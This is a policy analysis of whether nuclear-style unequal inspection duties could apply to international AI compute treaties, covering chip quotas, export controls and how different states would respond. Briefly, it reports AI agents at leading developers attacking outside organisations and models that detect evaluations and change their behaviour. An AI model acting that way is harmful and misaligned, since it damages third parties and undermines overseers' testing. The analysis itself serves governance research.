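Scher and Thiergart describe verification methods but don't propose a treaty text. They suggest reading their report as an answer to how the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement. Each country would have to show the other its chips, what the chips were doing, or the results of tests on its AI models, depending on the terms. Both would have the same duties, and countries outside the agreement would have none.

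However, those countries might lose access to chips. Scher and Thiergart say that concentrating compute in fewer places, such as through export controls, would make verification easier because fewer governments would have to take part. The two leading states could then agree to equal terms with each other, partly because other states had been unable to buy enough chips to matter.

Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could secretly carry out one large training run by combining several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each. If methods of spreading training across many sites kept improving, inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres, including some in countries that had never trained a leading model.

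### Would any of them exempt the leaders?

None of these proposals exempts the leading AI states from inspection or gives weaker AI states a heavier formal duty to admit inspectors. Two suggestions for managing without a broad treaty come closest to the NPT's unequal duty.

Scher and Thiergart note that if the United States kept its lead through export controls and very strong security, it could regulate the most advanced AI through its own laws, at least for a while. Without the need for an international agreement, it wouldn't have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States could replace some of its bans on chip exports with checks on how buyers use the chips. It wouldn't have to accept any checks in return.

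In the table, "equal" means that the same rule applies to every party, even if some would find it harder to live with.

| Proposal | Permission | Inspection duty | Where inspectors would mostly go | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield: Secure Chips Agreement | Unequal: only compliant states can import the best chips | Equal among members | The largest data centres | Unequal: probably the United States and its allies |
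| Scher and colleagues: MIRI's draft | Equal limits on training; unequal access to chip-making equipment | Equal, with lighter access at sensitive sites | Large data centres and chip factories | Very unequal: the United States and China each have a veto |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: draft treaty | Equal limits on training | Equal | Probably the countries with most chips | Slightly unequal: five permanent seats, no veto |
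| Scher and Thiergart: US–China verification | Depends on the agreement; export controls might keep chips from others | Equal for the two; none for others | The United States and China | Shared by the two; others have no say |

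## Does the nuclear case for unequal inspection apply to AI?

None of the main AI proposals exempts the United States or China from inspection, but either government could ask for an exemption and cite the NPT as a precedent. The nuclear-weapon states got their lighter duty through political bargaining. People who work on safeguards also defend it on practical grounds, with an argument in four steps:

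1. The treaty leaves five states with nuclear weapons and forbids them to everybody else.
2. Inspectors look for diversion of nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons.
3. In a state that already has weapons, diversion breaks no NPT rule and tells other governments very little.
4. Inspection there is therefore poor value, and inspectors should spend their time in the states that have renounced weapons.

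Even von Baeckmann, an adviser to the IAEA's deputy director general for safeguards, accepted much of this. He conceded in *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States* (1988) that safeguards in those states don't "make a direct contribution to non-proliferation".

The IAEA never fully applied the argument for unequal inspection. In 1986 its inspectors spent about 7,400 days in non-nuclear-weapon states and about 900 days, roughly 11 per cent of the total, at nine facilities in four nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union). Von Baeckmann thought inspecting the nuclear-weapon states was useful for other reasons. At a British enrichment plant, for example, it helped the IAEA develop a way to confirm that pipes contained no highly enriched uranium.

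The argument relies on its third step, and whether that step holds for AI depends on what a treaty would forbid the leading states from doing.

### If only weaker states had limits

The nuclear argument would fit well with a treaty that let the United States and China train any AI model they liked but forbade every other state to train one with more than 10²⁶ operations. If inspectors found a training run of 10²⁷ operations in Brazil, they would have caught a violation. The same run in Nevada would be legal, and other governments would already assume that American companies were doing runs of that size. With few inspectors available, it would make sense to send them to Brazil rather than Nevada.

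The nuclear precedent fits AI imperfectly because people can use chips remotely. A Brazilian developer could rent thousands of chips in Nevada over the internet, whereas Brazil couldn't operate an American reactor from Brazil to make plutonium. To enforce Brazil's limit, inspectors would need to know who was renting chips in American data centres. Cloud companies could tell them this from customer records without giving them access to American AI research, so the two classes of state would still have very different duties.

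A one-sided treaty is also based on the assumption that the main danger is the spread of AI to more countries. The serious AI incidents of 2026 arose at leading developers. OpenAI traced a July attack on the company Hugging Face to its own agents, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. If the worst danger is that a developer loses control of its most capable model, a treaty that inspects only weaker states will send inspectors to the wrong countries.

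### If every state had a quota

The third step fails if the treaty also limits the leading states. Suppose a leading state may hold 1,000,000 advanced chips and a weaker state 100,000. The leading state could still break the treaty by holding 1,100,000, and if an inspector found that many, every other government would want to know.

Suppose inspectors can count each state's chips to within 5 per cent. The table assumes, as before, that each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

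| | Leading state | Weaker state |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | 1,000,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
| Chips the state could hide within a 5 per cent error | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Time those hidden chips would need for 10²⁶ operations | 23 days | 230 days |
| Accuracy that would leave only 5,000 chips in doubt | 0.5 per cent | 5 per cent |

The margin of error in counting the leading state's chips is half the weaker state's entire quota. With the chips hidden within that margin, the leading state could train a very large model in under a month, while the weaker state would need most of a year with those hidden within its own. The same percentage error therefore gives the leading state much more room to cheat.

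Closing that gap takes more inspection in the leading state. Suppose each state secretly removed 5,000 chips by emptying racks in its declared data centres. In the weaker state, 5 per cent of the racks would be empty, so 60 random checks would again give inspectors about a 95 per cent chance of finding an empty one. In the leading state, only 0.5 per cent would be empty. Sixty checks would give about a 26 per cent chance, and inspectors would need around 600 to reach 95 per cent.

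The example assumes that errors grow in proportion to the number of chips. Honest clerical mistakes partly cancel out, so ten times as many chips might produce only about three times the error. But inspectors are looking for states that deliberately hide chips, and those errors don't cancel out because they all make the count too low.

The nuclear powers' behaviour supports this distinction. Under the START treaties, which limited American and Soviet (later Russian) long-range nuclear forces, each side admitted the other's inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes how START I allowed routine visits, short-notice visits and a permanent presence at certain facilities, where inspectors could examine every vehicle and container big enough to hold something the treaty limited. The same two governments had left most of their civilian nuclear plants outside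 IAEA inspection, but they accepted far more intrusive checks once each had a limit that the other wanted to verify.

Von Baeckmann expected the same logic to apply to IAEA safeguards. He wrote that inspecting all civilian material in the nuclear-weapon states would have "direct relevance" once agreements reduced their arsenals.

At least one powerful state has broken an arms-control promise that nobody checked. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons for everyone but has no inspectors. It then ran a secret weapons programme that employed more than 50,000 people, and other governments learned its scale only when scientists defected, beginning in 1989.

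START doesn't show that a leading state would admit inspectors from everywhere. In *Who Watches?*, a short study of past arms control agreements, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) found that the two parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 bilateral verification arrangements. Other countries had to take the two parties' word for the results. START inspections also depended on the two governments getting on well enough to continue them, and Russia stopped admitting American inspectors in 2022.

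The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe is closer to a compute quota than the Non-Proliferation Treaty is. Its members had different ceilings on tanks, artillery and aircraft, but the same inspection rules applied to all of them. Under those rules, a state with more declared military units and sites had to accept more inspections.

Equal inspection wouldn't make unequal quotas fair. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, describes the nuclear regime as "structural domination", partly because of its unequal permissions. A treaty that gave one country ten times as many chips as another would invite the same complaint, no matter how carefully inspectors counted both countries' chips.

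### The leaders' secrets

A leading state could accept that its quota needs checking and still argue that inspection would harm it more than any other state. Coe and Vaynman (2020) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring must reveal enough about a state's weapons to show that it is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. They consider this tension the main obstacle to arms control.

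This problem is known as the transparency-security tradeoff. Harack, Trager and colleagues find in *Verification for International AI Governance* that its severity depends on how sensitive the information is, how much inspectors learn beyond what they need, and what the other side can find out by itself. If foreign spies have already discovered everything an inspector might see by accident, admitting the inspector reveals no new secrets. Saddam Hussein, by contrast, obstructed United Nations inspectors because he feared that information about his security forces would help foreign powers attack him.

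Inspectors in a large AI data centre could learn more than they need to check compliance. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs to each other. To confirm that a run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips the operator had, how they were connected and how busy they were. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks were and which sites worked for its military or intelligence services. Harack and colleagues add that an army that relied on AI chips wouldn't want a rival to know where all its chips were.

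Better monitoring tools won't necessarily help. Daley points out that AI systems that spot a forbidden training run in a set of records can also extract secrets from them, and that future systems may extract more from stored data. A cautious government will release less. Its rivals will then be less sure that it is complying, and opponents of the treaty will demand more access, which makes the government more cautious.

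Experts can't settle the argument by declaring how much checking is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, but the choice between three and seven was a political judgement about risk. The two sides had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal.

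The tradeoff gives a leading state a serious reason to resist inspection, but that reason is almost the opposite of the nuclear argument. The IAEA skips most plants in nuclear-weapon states because it would learn little of value there, whereas leading AI states would object that inspectors might learn too much. If other governments granted an exemption on those grounds, they would give up information they needed.

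A state with secrets can also ask for inspection methods that reveal less. Harack and colleagues describe hardware that would let inspectors monitor chips closely without learning exactly where they were. Daley wants systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what the inspectors kept. Researchers have measured and reduced how much information leaks in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole treaty against a hostile government. If it did, it could protect a Brazilian company as well as an American one, since weaker states also have secrets, as Brazil's centrifuges show.

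None of this guarantees that the leaders would agree. Daley thinks a state that expected its lead to give it a lasting and decisive advantage would have little reason to share warnings of its progress. The superpowers' nuclear agreements rested partly on rough parity, which may not exist in AI. In a later book, Vaynman argues that rivals have sometimes accepted intensive inspection as a calculated risk, after political change at home created uncertainty. Secrets and a strong lead may explain why a leading state gets an exemption, but its quota still needs checking just as much.

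### What a small hidden cluster is worth

Hidden chips may also matter more in a state with few or no declared chips than in one with many. A state's first nuclear weapon changes its position in the world far more than its three-hundredth. Similarly, 5,000 hidden chips would add only 0.5 per cent to the leading state's million, but they could be the entire AI programme of a state whose quota was zero.

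How far this reasoning applies depends on whether AI has a threshold like building the first bomb. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that it doesn't. Even an old, crude nuclear weapon has enormous strategic value, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. The article allows that superintelligence might be an exception if its creator gained a lasting advantage. But a state with a million chips and the best researchers would be more likely to get there first than one with 5,000 chips.

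The leading state could probably do more with the same 5,000 chips, too, because it would have experienced engineers, unpublished algorithms and existing models to build on. Treaty members might still have good reasons to worry about a small cluster elsewhere, for example in a country that had threatened its neighbours. Inspectors should therefore spend some of their time searching carefully for undeclared clusters in states that claim to have none, but this is no reason to stop counting the other million chips.

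### Who has to prove a negative?

Harack and colleagues use the phrase "asymmetric burden of proof" to mean that a state can easily prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but will struggle to prove it doesn't have one. This asymmetry is between two kinds of claim. It differs from unequal inspection duties because it would exist even in a treaty that treated every state identically.

Compute accounting limits how much AI work a state can do in secret, because chips are finite and any chip whose work the state can explain is unavailable for secret work. This reasoning fails if the state has a secret chip factory, although the engineers and money it uses in known factories are unavailable for a hidden one.

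Which states have to prove their compliance depends on the terms of the treaty. If it limited only weaker states, the leaders would have nothing to prove. If it set quotas, every state would have to show that it had no extra chips. This would take the most work for the leaders, because they had the most chips to account for, and would be easiest for a country with no large data centres and too little electricity to run one.

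Inspection becomes harder if a treaty limits what AI models can do instead of how many chips a state may have, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. As Rost points out, nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but there is no equivalent for what an AI model can do. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't prove that a model has none. Some recent models also detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour.

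### Are chips enough like uranium?

Some critics reject the nuclear comparison regardless of who would be inspected. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, note that nuclear weapons require special materials, which inspectors can detect even in tiny traces. They describe AI as "essentially software-based and general-purpose" and conclude that IAEA-style safeguards would not work for it.

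Copying is the hardest of these differences for inspectors to handle. Once a developer has trained a model, somebody can copy the file and run it elsewhere. Daley warns that if inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after the model has been copied, they will be too late to prevent the violation's effects. Copying also weakens the case for inspecting only weaker states. If a spy stole a model from an American company, another country could gain an ability that the treaty denied it, without training anything itself. Inspectors looking for large training runs there would find none. They would have needed to check how well the American company guarded its files.

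Heavy inspection is a greater burden on whoever has to accept it when the technology has many uses. According to AI Frontiers, nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI has uses in nearly every industry. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how a technology's mix of uses affects arms control. Daley borrows its comparison of missile silos, which are easy to see and have one purpose, with biotechnology, where the same tank might produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. He places AI data centres between the two, since they are large and visible but do many kinds of work. Comprehensive safeguards mostly affected a country's nuclear industry, but a similar duty for AI could bring inspectors into its universities, banks and hospitals. Imposing that duty only on weaker states would therefore burden them more than the NPT did.

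Private companies own most of the important chips and models, but private nuclear operators have also kept accounts for the IAEA for decades, with their governments passing on the reports. A harder problem is that AI companies build data centres in other countries and rent them to customers in still others. If an American company put 50,000 chips in a country with a quota of 100,000, the treaty would need a rule for whose quota they counted against. Counting them by location would use up half the host's quota, and the host would have to admit inspectors to check chips that it might not control.

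Supporters of limits on compute respond that the supply of chips is concentrated. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Harack and colleagues think even a small group of the countries in this supply chain could strongly influence how the world governs AI.

AI Frontiers doubts this will last. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, Chinese companies may eventually match their foreign competitors, and better algorithms can get more out of each chip. Smuggling worries a quota treaty's inspectors less, because they can tolerate some missing chips if they know roughly how many there are. Better algorithms are a more serious problem because if developers learned to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the chips, even a perfect count would no longer show who could build one, and the treaty's members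 would have to lower the quotas. Daley accepts this and treats training compute as a useful warning sign for now.

Because the supply of AI chips is concentrated, inspectors could count them, but mostly at factories and companies in the United States and its partner countries. If a treaty exempted the leading states from inspection, inspectors could not start counting in the places where it would be easiest.

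### Equal duties for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same inspection duties to strong and weak states. It bans chemical weapons for all 193 members and has no privileged class. The United States and Russia had the largest stockpiles, so they had the most weapons to destroy under inspection.

The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose founders modelled it on the IAEA. Members declare their relevant chemical plants, and the OPCW chooses which to visit. A country with a large chemical industry therefore gets more inspections than a country with hardly any, even though both have the same duty.

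But the number of inspections doesn't keep pace with the size of the industry. For the plants that pose less risk, the Convention limits a country to three inspections a year plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, up to 20 in total. A country with 20 such sites can receive four inspections a year, or one for every five sites, while a country with 1,000 can receive 20, or one for every 50. The limit resembles the IAEA's square-root formula, and it would work badly for a compute quota because the state with the most chips already has the most room to hide some.

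Any member can also request a challenge inspection of another. Wasil and colleagues explain that the accused state can't refuse, and that the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours. Some seats go to the countries with the most advanced chemical industries in each region, but no country has a veto. Under MIRI's draft AI treaty, by contrast, the United States and China would both have to approve an inspection before it could begin.

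No state used this power in the Convention's first 25 years. Equal duties didn't make enforcement equal. Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and Russia protected it in the Security Council.

The United States has also made exceptions for itself. The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* lets the President refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". Congress passed this law in 1998, a year after the Convention took effect. The Senate had already approved joining on the condition that no sample collected in the United States could go to a foreign laboratory. Other governments must therefore trust an American laboratory's analysis of American samples.

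The Convention itself contains neither exception. Any member could pass similar laws, but a weaker state that turned inspectors away would probably face more pressure to back down. The President's power can do some damage even if it is never used, because another government can cite the American law when it wants to keep inspectors out.

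## Would weaker AI states accept heavier inspection?

Nobody has offered a government a compute treaty with unequal inspection duties, so any answer is an inference. The best evidence comes from governments that have decided how much checking to accept in return for American AI chips. Those checks come from a supplier rather than an international agency, and they are lighter than a treaty would need.

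A government considering such a treaty would weigh three gains against three costs. It might get better access to chips, more security (because inspectors would also be checking its rivals) and relief from penalties that the treaty's members imposed on outsiders. In return it would give up some secrets, lose some status by accepting a duty that stronger states escaped, and pay to host the inspectors. It accepts if

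**chip access + added security + avoided penalties > lost secrets + lost status + cost of hosting**

with everything measured against its best alternative.

Suppose a state could import 100,000 top chips if it let inspectors in. If it refused, a rival supplier would sell it 60,000 chips that were half as fast, equivalent to 30,000 top chips. Accepting inspection therefore gains it the equivalent of 70,000 top chips. A government that dislikes inspection as much as losing 50,000 top chips would accept. If the rival's chips became as fast as the best, accepting would gain it only 40,000, and the same government would refuse the same inspections.

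A weaker AI state that rejects heavier inspection might get a better treaty. None of the main proposals gives weaker states a heavier formal duty, so a government that expects to get equal terms by holding out has little reason to accept unequal ones.

### The export tiers of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers by their access to advanced chips. The United States and 18 close allies, including France, Japan and South Korea, could buy them almost freely. China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes could buy hardly any. Most other countries, including India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, each faced a limit on how many they could import.

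Buyers in the middle tier could get more chips by accepting security conditions. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes the rule's aim as giving access to companies and destinations "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations". Some of the conditions for companies that the United States had approved as buyers were due to start in January 2026 (JD Supra, 2025).

The ranking put ten members of the European Union in the top tier and seventeen in the middle one, and the European Commission objected. *The AI divide*, an opinion article in Global Voices, complained that the rule favoured the Global North and left African countries with limited access. It said separate deals with Washington were unlikely to be much better, because many African governments lack the expertise and bargaining power to get good terms.

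On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

This shows that ranking countries in public harms diplomatic relations. Countries in the middle tier never had to decide whether to accept the conditions, so it isn't evidence that they would have refused. American chip companies had also lobbied hard against the rule because they stood to lose sales.

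### Five countries in November 2026

The United States went back to singling out countries on 16 November 2026. Under a new rule, exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the American government sees a higher than normal risk that chips will end up serving China. The rule also formally cancelled the 2025 tiers, according to HeadTopics' *US tightens AI chip export rules*.

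Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026) reports that officials will judge each licence application partly on the importing country's own export controls and on how well its authorities cooperate with the United States. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, limits on other kinds of chip or a lower rank in the American export system. Companies with an American parent need no licence but must report monthly on who is involved, what the equipment is and where it goes.

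The rule also covers data centres anywhere that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. It applies above 12 million points of "total processing performance", the American measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one.

HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong responded on 17 November by saying Singapore could help American officials inspect companies there if the United States had concerns. American officials had already checked chips on site at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, in June 2025. Investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, but the company denies breaking the law. Wong also said that Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, so he was offering cooperation without accepting a legal duty.

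Wong had good reasons to cooperate. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue on paper, but only about 1 per cent of the chips were in use there. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that the government said it didn't condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. Refusing inspectors might have damaged Singapore's status more than admitting them would have, because its reputation as a place to do business depends on trust.

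Malaysia, which has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, asked for clarification and told its operators to comply. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*, Brazil's government was considering whether to challenge the rule or negotiate, but officials weren't very worried and accepted that the United States has broad control over the supply of chips.

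Singapore and Malaysia cooperated even though none of the five governments could send its own officials to check chips in Nevada. Their cooperation is the closest parallel so far to weaker AI states accepting unequal inspection. But American officials want to know who has the chips and who is renting them. A treaty's inspectors would also want to know what a government's own researchers were doing with the chips, which Singapore hasn't offered to show anyone.

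The exemption for American companies revives a grievance from the 1960s, when West German companies feared that inspections would burden them but not their competitors. A Singaporean cloud company now needs a licence for new chips, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft can bring the same chips into Singapore and file a monthly report. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, expects delays of months for some new projects. He told CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that lenders will wait if a company can't say when its chips will arrive.

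### A state with almost no compute

Most countries have very little for inspectors to see. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 survey that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips used for AI. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters, and China has about 15 per cent.

Under a compute treaty, a state without large AI computing clusters would give up few secrets and rarely host an inspector. Countries without reactors were in a similar position in 1970, and many of them ratified the NPT quickly. A state without large clusters would probably sign a compute treaty too, if the paperwork was light.

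Paperwork could still be a problem for small countries. Some took decades to conclude nuclear safeguards agreements because they had too few officials to do the work. A treaty that required governments to find every cluster above 16 chips, as MIRI's draft does, would be much harder for them to carry out than one that covered only large data centres.

The gains are small as well. Access to a hundred thousand advanced chips is worth little to a country that can't power or pay for them. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, count about 260 data centres in Africa, less than 6 per cent of the American total. They think poorer countries are more likely to cooperate over affordable computing power, freely available models, data in local languages and AI for public services. In their view, inclusion means being able to test models, build datasets and use computing power, which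 signing a treaty doesn't provide.

A government might also look ahead. Heavy inspection places no burden on a country with no data centres, but the duty to accept it would remain when the country built some. Kenya or Senegal might then have to open its new data centres to inspectors while American companies kept theirs closed.

Recent AI diplomacy shows that many of these states will sign documents, but it gives little evidence that they would accept inspection. Eighty-six countries, including the United States and China, supported the declaration from the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, which did not commit them to admitting inspectors. Nawar, in *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, argues that the United States could accept the declaration because it was purely voluntary, whereas the statement the country had refused to sign at the Paris summit a year earlier might have led to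 binding rules.

The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, but neither has inspectors. The clearest call for verification by governments is still the one Finland and Norway launched in September 2026. It asks for checks on the most advanced models, which few of its supporters could build.

### A chip importer in the Gulf

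The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money and energy and are eager to become AI powers, but they depend on foreign chips. They have already accepted conditions to get the chips.

G42, the leading Emirati AI company, began removing Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. The two companies also gave the American and Emirati governments binding security assurances. When the United States and the Emirates announced a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the Emirati government promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology.

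In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the export of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to G42 and the same number to the Saudi company Humain. Both had to meet what the department called rigorous security and reporting requirements, though its announcement didn't describe them.

These deals suggest that a Gulf state would accept quite intrusive checks if its chips depended on them. Cai and Guan list both countries, along with India and Brazil, among those that want to shape the rules themselves, so they might resent a lower status. But both have accepted conditions from the United States that it doesn't accept from them.

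But the same deals give both states a good alternative to a treaty. If the Emirates can already buy chips by satisfying Washington, joining a treaty would bring it more inspections without giving it access to more chips. Chip access would persuade it to join only if the United States and other suppliers refused to sell to any state outside the treaty. Nuclear suppliers did not adopt a general rule of this kind until the 1990s, but Belfield would include one in his Secure Chips Agreement from the start. American policy has been moving the other way, from a worldwide rule in January 2025 to separate deals and a short list of suspect countries.

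The Emirates' consent might not be enough, either. American companies will run many of the chips in Abu Dhabi, and the US government may not want international inspectors, perhaps including Chinese ones, to see what those companies are doing. A host state can offer inspectors access to a data centre, but the most valuable secrets inside belong to the foreign companies using it.

### A middle power with its own AI industry

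India, France, Japan, South Korea and Brazil would find the choice harder. Each has researchers and companies with secrets to protect, and each hopes to do more than rent American computing power. American chip rules in 2025 placed France, Japan and South Korea in the top tier and India and Brazil in the middle one. No recent American chip rule has tested whether the three top-tier countries would accept a heavier duty than the United States.

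Japan and South Korea, which depend on American military protection, have long accepted full nuclear inspection and might accept an unequal compute treaty for the same reasons. But they have more bargaining power than most chip importers, because South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory in AI chips and Japanese companies supply materials and machines that chip factories need. West Germany used similar bargaining power around 1970 to get strict limits on what inspectors could see, and Japan later obtained comparable treatment. Japan and South Korea would probably bargain over the terms for years and then join.

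France would be giving up more status than the others, because it has been lightly inspected under the NPT. French officials would have no obvious reason to agree to a compute treaty that subjected France to the same inspections as Finland while exempting the United States.

India has learned that refusing unequal terms can work in its favor. It regained much of its nuclear trade in 2008 without joining the NPT. The chip tiers were a smaller example, because the United States dropped the limit on India four months after announcing it. An Indian government offered a second-class position in a compute treaty could reasonably expect a better offer later.

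Brazil might seem the state most certain to refuse, because it objects to the NPT's two classes of state and still rejects the Additional Protocol. Some Brazilians have objected to the new chip rule in similar terms. Antonelli (2026), in *Entre Washington e Pequim*, accepts that the United States has serious security reasons, but writes that Brazil's freedom to decide on its own technology now depends on a foreign power.

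Refusing would hurt Brazil more this time, though. It could turn down the Additional Protocol without much harm because it had its own enrichment technology and the supplier countries left it a way to keep trading, but it makes no advanced AI chips. Igor Lucena, a Brazilian economist quoted in Tribuna do Paraná's *EUA impõem restrições à venda de chips avançados para o Brasil*, thinks Brazil will struggle to import the most sophisticated ones from anywhere else. Without them, he says, it would be limited to simpler kinds of AI. The government also wants to buy a supercomputer, and Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, warns that the licence requirement could affect the purchase.

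Brazil lets inspectors count its declared uranium but resists wider searches. It might accept a similar compromise on AI, letting inspectors count the chips in its data centres but not enter research laboratories or look for undeclared clusters. This is a guess based on Brazil's nuclear record, and Brazilian officials could decide that chips are different.

### China, if offered less than the United States

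China is a leading AI state, but it has much less computing power than the United States. A treaty might therefore offer it terms that include a smaller quota or heavier inspection.

American trade rules already offer China less. In January 2026 the United States began to consider licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips first, and the buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. Total shipments of each product to China may be no more than half of what American customers receive, according to the Federal Register. In November, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

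Buying chips on those terms would be very different from signing a treaty that made the terms permanent. A Chinese company can buy American chips this year and still help Chinese manufacturers replace them later. A treaty might prevent that.

China has better alternatives to accepting inspection than any other weaker AI state. The United States has limited China's access to advanced chips since 2022, so the threat of cutting them off has already lost much of its force. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, told a panel in the autumn of 2026 that America is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reports. A government that expects to catch up has good reason to refuse a treaty that would keep it in second place.

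Beijing's reaction to the November chip rule is consistent with this. Its commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. Unlike Singapore, China didn't offer to help American officials check its data centres. China would almost certainly reject heavier inspection than the United States accepted. It might accept equal inspection, as the Soviet Union did in treaties limiting long-range nuclear forces, although the Soviet Union already had rough parity with the United States when it signed them.

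### What the two governments have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI within their trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed on a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. A meeting of the dialogue is due by November.

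On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans under which the United States and China would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials hadn't said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on.

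Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't be allowed to take major military action by itself. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his account and Xinhua's, in which Xi spoke more generally of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement, but neither Bessent's remarks nor Xinhua's account confirms it.

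These arrangements would involve no inspections. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would also be extremely hard to verify, because inspectors counting chips couldn't tell who gave an order. The two leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, with their disputes over chips unresolved.

The dialogue does show what terms these two governments find acceptable. Each would send and receive warnings as an equal. Other countries have no part in it, even though an incident at an American or Chinese company could easily affect them.

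### Could chip suppliers apply as much pressure as nuclear suppliers?

Chip suppliers have leverage because there are few of them. Belfield cites a forecast that the largest training run of 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ operations and need tens of millions of H100-class chips. It would also need five gigawatts of electricity, which he says is roughly what a city of a million people uses. No state could get that many chips by smuggling.

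But very few weaker AI states plan to train such a model. If a government only wants good AI for its hospitals and tax offices, it can download a model someone else trained. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, considers these "open-weight" models one of the main ways for poorer countries to build AI capacity. Smaller versions run on ordinary servers. The cost of using a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024.

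Nuclear suppliers could threaten to stop sending fuel, and a reactor without fuel eventually shuts down. Nobody can take back a model once a country has downloaded it, and the country would fall behind only if developers stopped making newer models available for download. Access to chips is therefore a strong incentive to accept inspection for a state that wants to train its own leading models, but a weak one for a state content to use other people's.

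Gomes points out that a country relying on models downloaded from others still can't build one from scratch for its own language and institutions. Losing access to chips would therefore still hurt countries with larger ambitions, such as India and Brazil.

Rival suppliers could weaken the threat further. China makes its own AI chips and might sell them to states that refused inspection, much as West Germany sold nuclear technology to Brazil in 1975 on easier terms than the United States wanted. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model in January 2025 despite American export restrictions. To discourage the use of Chinese chips, the United States warned companies in May 2025 that using certain Huawei chips could break American export law, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report. For now, the best chips are hard to get outside the American supply chain.

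A treaty that included China could prevent this competition, because both main suppliers would then refuse to sell to countries outside it. The United States and the Soviet Union managed something similar with nuclear fuel. But China would have to want the treaty, and it would probably expect equal terms.

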